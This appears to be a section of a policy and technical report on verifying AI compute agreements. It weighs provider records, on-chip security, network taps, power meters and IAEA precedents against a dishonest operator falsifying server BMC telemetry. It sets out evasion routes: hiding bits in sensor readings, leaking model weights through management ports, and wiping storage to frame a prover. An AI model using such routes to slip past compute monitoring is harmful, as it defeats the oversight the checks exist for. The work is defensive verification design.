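Some proposals rely heavily on data that operators already collect. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving compute providers, the companies that supply large amounts of computing power, a role like that of banks, which must keep records on their customers and help prevent illicit payments. A provider would record how much computing each customer used, check customers' identities and some of their activities, and in some cases cut off those who broke the rules. Heim and colleagues expect that providers could tell from billing information and basic technical data whether a large job was training or inference and how much computing it used.

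This scheme assumes that the customer might cheat and the provider is honest. A compromised BMC fleet could corrupt the provider's power and temperature data, but it would not change an invoice for 2,000 GPUs over 90 days. The scheme is weaker if the provider is cheating. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to apply to the leading AI firms that run their own data centers, but those firms would be keeping the records on themselves.

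Baker and colleagues designed their proposal for states that are determined to cheat. It has six "largely independent" layers, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others:

- security features in the AI chips, which would sign records of what the chips ran
- network taps, which would copy data passing between chips or servers
- analog sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
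- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

None of the six needs a power reading from the operator's BMCs. For the analog layer, Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the power distribution unit that supplies each server, with tamper-evident packaging and video cameras to reveal interference. Inspectors might also have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators. The Swiss university EPFL had meters in a similar place but ran them itself. In an agreement between states, the verifier would need to vet the meters and control their data.

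The most distrustful design comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya assumes that the prover is a government working with all of its domestic companies. Neither side trusts any chip that it did not make in its own country, even after inspecting it, so the verifier would not trust the BMCs in the prover's servers. The evidence comes from network taps instead:

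1. A tap copies the data entering and leaving a group of servers and calculates hashes of it.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to isolated computers at the site.
4. Those computers rerun the declared work and check that it produces the same output.

The prover can't substitute different data in step 3 because the hashes would not match. None of the steps uses a power reading, so a false one would have no effect. Cankaya presents the design as a draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes, so the design is not yet evidence that such a system would work.

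| Source of evidence | Would it survive a fully dishonest BMC fleet? | What it might still share with the BMCs |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's records | Billing records would, but power and temperature records would not | The same owner, if the provider is also the AI developer |
| Security features in AI chips | Probably, because the chips sign their own records | The power supply, if the BMC can change the chip's voltage |
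| Network taps | Yes, if they cover the management network | The servers that store the prover's copy of the data |
| Verifier's power meters | Yes | Any BMC temperatures that the verifier uses to interpret the power readings |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Yes | Dashboards that could mislead honest staff |

### What separate instruments might still share with the BMCs

A tap is useful only if the prover has no way around it. Cankaya assumes that the prover can communicate with the monitored servers only through tapped links. Every BMC has its own network port, so the verifier would have to tap the management network as well as the main one. The port on the Argus card runs at 1 gigabit per second. If the host could pass data to the BMC that quickly, a 1-terabyte model could leave through one port in about 2.2 hours, without the BMC falsifying any readings.

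The readings could also carry hidden messages. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a tap for every link between a data center and the outside world. They point out that a verifier can't confirm GPU temperatures, fan speeds or power-supply readings by rerunning a program, and suggest rules to limit how much of this data leaves the site.

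The 504 compute trays in the 28-rack fleet produce about 435 million readings a day. If the prover hid one bit in the last digit of each, it could send out 54 megabytes a day. Sending out a 1-terabyte model this way would take about 50 years, but 54 megabytes holds roughly nine million words of text. Collecting detailed telemetry as extra evidence could therefore give the prover a way to send out the results of hidden work.

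Some of the six layers also depend on each other. The on-chip layer requires approved firmware to run continuously, because a prover could otherwise load it only for the checks. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to confirm this, including using electricity meters to show that the chips have stayed on. If the verifier took that evidence from BMCs, a compromised BMC could hide a restart. If the verifier used its own meters, the check would not depend on the BMC, but a flaw in the meters could weaken both the on-chip and the analog layer.

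The analog layer has a similar weakness. A chip's energy use per calculation depends partly on its temperature, so one of Baker and colleagues' methods for estimating computation from power would account for temperature. A verifier with an accurate power meter could still get a wrong estimate if it used temperatures from the BMC.

The verifier may also have to start work before the separate instruments are ready. Baker and colleagues say that precise measurement might require a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. They expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and they consider the three layers that rely on people the quickest to set up. If states signed an agreement in a hurry, the operator's host-reported telemetry might be the only technical data available at many sites, and the verifier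 would have to rely on it.

### Do the metrics share one management plane?

The second premise is only partly true. An intruder who controlled every BMC would still have to break into the hosts and switches to falsify NVML readings and traffic counts, unless they also controlled a fleet manager that stored this data. The verifier could reduce this risk by collecting each metric separately, before the fleet manager combines them.

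Separate collection helps much less against a dishonest prover, because the prover owns every route. The shared fraction in the beta-factor model would then be close to one, even if the equipment had nothing in common. A verifier judging how much a second reading adds should therefore ask who controls the sensor and the route before asking whether the route includes a BMC.

### Could an adversary control the whole fleet?

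An intruder needs a flaw, a stolen password or a compromised update to get in. Attackers have exploited BMC flaws on real servers, but no public case shows an intruder falsifying the readings of a whole fleet.

An intruder who wanted to hide a training run would also need GPUs to run it on. Taking thousands of them from an honest operator would be hard to conceal, because staff would notice that machines were unavailable or that other jobs had slowed down. A paying customer could instead rent the GPUs openly, describe the work as something permitted and alter the telemetry to match, misleading both the provider and the verifier. To alter the telemetry, the customer would have to reach the BMCs from its rented hosts, a route that careful providers block.

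A dishonest prover already administers the BMCs and the fleet manager, so it can edit stored readings without exploiting any flaw. The manufacturer's signature checks can constrain it only if the verifier queries the BMCs directly and the prover does not hold the signing key.

These checks would also fail if the manufacturer cooperated with the prover. Cankaya assumes that a government can enlist all of its domestic companies, which would include any server manufacturers and firmware suppliers. A prover that bought its servers abroad might be more constrained, but it could still look for a flaw or edit readings after they left the BMC.

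Baker and colleagues suggest that the power to approve an AI chip's firmware might be transferred from an untrusted manufacturer to the verifier by revoking the old keys. The same approach could work for BMCs, but the operator would then need the verifier's approval for every security fix. If approval took a month, intruders would have a month to exploit a publicly known flaw.

Inspection is the other constraint on a dishonest prover. Inspectors could choose BMCs at random, read the firmware from the memory chips with their own equipment and compare it with an approved copy. That way, they would not need to rely on potentially altered firmware to report its own contents. However, the prover could buy the same model of server and practice attacks in private. Cankaya warns that cheaters would use only attacks that had proved reliable on such replicas.

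A prover also has to trust the people who carry out the deception. Baker and colleagues note that the engineers who defeat a verification system, or the data-center staff who work alongside them, could report the deception. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so a verifier might be able to contact most of the leading ones. But altering BMC firmware may not require such rare skills. Editing a database certainly doesn't, and one or two administrators might be able to do it.

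### Framing an honest prover

An intruder might instead want an honest prover to look guilty. Suppose the prover has declared all 28 racks idle, and the intruder makes the racks' BMCs report a total of 3,360 kW. The verifier would see what looked like 2,000 GPUs doing undeclared work. A rival company might want this, and so might a state that wanted the agreement to collapse.

In some ways, framing is easier than hiding a training run. The intruder needs no GPUs, and the false readings only have to last until the verifier notices them. The intruder might even benefit if someone discovered the tampering, because the verifier would then have reason to doubt all the telemetry, including the correct readings.

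If the electricity company's separate meter showed no extra 3,360 kW, the honest prover would have good evidence that the BMC readings were false. The prover would also have strong reason to let inspectors in. The meter would not help if the intruder took control of the hosts and ran real calculations on them, because the extra power use would be real.

Network taps would not entirely prevent framing either. In Cankaya's design, a prover fails the check if it can't supply the data matching a hash. The servers that hold this data probably have BMCs too, and the iLOBleed implant could wipe a server's disks through its BMC. An intruder who wiped the storage servers this way could make an honest prover fail. The prover could protect itself by keeping a second copy on machines with a separate management plane.

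### Would the deception stay hidden?

A party to an agreement usually wants to cheat without anyone finding out, which gives the verifier an advantage. Cankaya draws on the covert-adversary model from *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell. An openly hostile attacker can fail many times and keep trying. A covert adversary loses if the verifier catches it once, so the verifier doesn't have to make cheating impossible. In Cankaya's summary, cheating does not pay when:

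**p·C > G**

- **p** is the chance that the verifier catches the cheat.
- **C** is the cost to the cheat of getting caught.
- **G** is what the cheat expects to gain.

If the loss from getting caught would be five times the possible gain from cheating, a detection chance above 20% is enough to deter it. Repeated checks can reach that level even if each one is unlikely to catch the cheating. Suppose a daily check has a 2% chance of exposing a false record. Over a 90-day training run, the chance that at least one check succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁹⁰, or about 84%. Over a two-day test of a dangerous ability, it is only 4%.

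This calculation assumes that each check has an independent chance of success. If all 90 checks compare two sets of BMC readings that the same person has falsified, they could all fail for the same reason. Repeating the checks helps only if the verifier uses something the prover does not control.

A portable power meter would be enough. Suppose 100 of the 504 compute trays report false power readings. An inspector who measured 10 trays at random would have about an 89% chance of including at least one of the 100. The prover would have to hand over its readings before learning which trays the inspector had chosen, because otherwise it could correct those readings first. The difference between the reported and measured power would also have to be larger than the normal error of the instruments.

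Cankaya's design lets the verifier re-examine old evidence with better software, so a cheating prover would have to anticipate detection methods that don't exist yet. Stored BMC readings could be rechecked in the same way if the verifier received a hash of them when they were recorded. Later software might then find a pattern in false readings that had looked convincing years earlier.

The covert adversary model does not fit every adversary. An unknown intruder may have little to lose from discovery, since the verifier might find the altered firmware but never learn who installed it, as with iLOBleed. A prover that no longer cares about the agreement does not fit either, although the verifier would at least see it refuse to cooperate.

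### Telling malice from malfunction

Deterrence also depends on what happens after a check fails. A mismatch between two power readings could come from a false record, a badly calibrated sensor or a mistake in the verifier's software. On the Summit supercomputer, two measurements of server power differed by an average of 11%, though nothing suggested that anyone had cheated.

Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that a prover is cheating. In any month, a cheating prover has a 50% chance of producing an unexplained mismatch, and an honest prover has a 5% chance. After one mismatch, the chance that the prover is cheating rises to about 34%, so it is still more likely to be honest. A second mismatch the next month would raise the figure to 84% if the two mismatches had unrelated causes. If both came from the same faulty sensor, the second would add almost no evidence of cheating.

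Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical error as a deliberate violation, but that a prover might feel safe violating the agreement if it could explain away every anomaly as a fault. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common. The two sides would also agree on a procedure for investigating mismatches, and each investigation would have to attribute the mismatch to either technical error or malice.

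Baker and colleagues describe how such a procedure could escalate. The verifier would ask for an explanation, then inspect the suspicious site more intensively, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI computing during the investigation. Partial penalties could deter a prover from committing many small violations, each too ambiguous to punish.

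A dishonest prover could also blame hackers for altered readings, and the many documented flaws in BMCs would make that claim plausible. It could even leave a known flaw unpatched to keep the excuse available. An agreement could discourage this by requiring the prover to keep its firmware up to date and to preserve evidence after an attack. Failure to do either would be a violation, regardless of who had altered the readings.

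### How nuclear inspectors use an operator's instruments

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, faces much the same question when deciding whether to use a facility's own instruments. Under its agreements with states, it must make full use of their accounting systems and avoid unnecessary duplication. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) explains how the agency approached this. Zendel worked for the IAEA and Tolk for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States.

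Sharing instruments can save money, disturb the operator less and reduce inspectors' exposure to radiation. It can also make cheating easier, because the operator knows exactly how well the instruments perform and may see the data. The IAEA therefore set strict conditions for equipment that it used jointly with an operator:

- Specialists had to look for weaknesses in the system as the two sides would actually use it.
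- The IAEA kept the equipment under seal, and the operator could not touch it unless an inspector was present.
- The IAEA had to approve and install every software update.
- The operator could not see the data until it had made its own declaration. Otherwise, it could adjust the declaration to take advantage of measurement errors.

The IAEA could still use data from operators' equipment that it did not trust, but only as additional information to check against other evidence. In some cases, extra measures to authenticate data could make up for equipment that did not meet every condition. Operators often asked why the agency did not trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that such trust would often allow an operator to alter the equipment or the data, so the agency had to treat its partner as a potential adversary.

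The IAEA also assumed a very capable adversary. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, describe it as the facility's operator backed by the host state, which is the same as the dishonest prover in an AI agreement. The IAEA expected this adversary to have copies of the equipment to practice on. The adversary might also place shielding or a radiation source near a sensor to make a genuine instrument give a misleading reading, much as a power cap does in a data center.

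The agency's main technical protection was to have the equipment sign each reading as close to the sensor as possible. Tolk and colleagues explain that signed data can then travel through unprotected cables. In at least one installation, the signed data crossed the host country's network and was stored on the host country's computers. At another site, the designers put the electronics far from the sensors and left the cables between them unprotected, so workers later had to install several hundred meters of tamper-indicating conduit.

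An AI agreement could take the same approach, using sealed sensors that sign readings before they reach the BMC. This would also protect an honest prover. Tolk and colleagues warn that when nobody can authenticate the data, an error or tampering by an unknown adversary can cast needless suspicion on a legitimate facility.

BMCs would have difficulty meeting the IAEA's conditions for joint use, because operators need them every day and see the readings before anyone else. If the 28-rack fleet needed 15 tray repairs a month and each involved access to a sealed BMC, an inspector would have to be present about every other day. A more practical approach would be to treat BMC readings as the IAEA treated untrusted operator data, and compare them with the verifier's own meters. The verifier would have reason to investigate a mismatch, but would not count a match as a second measurement.
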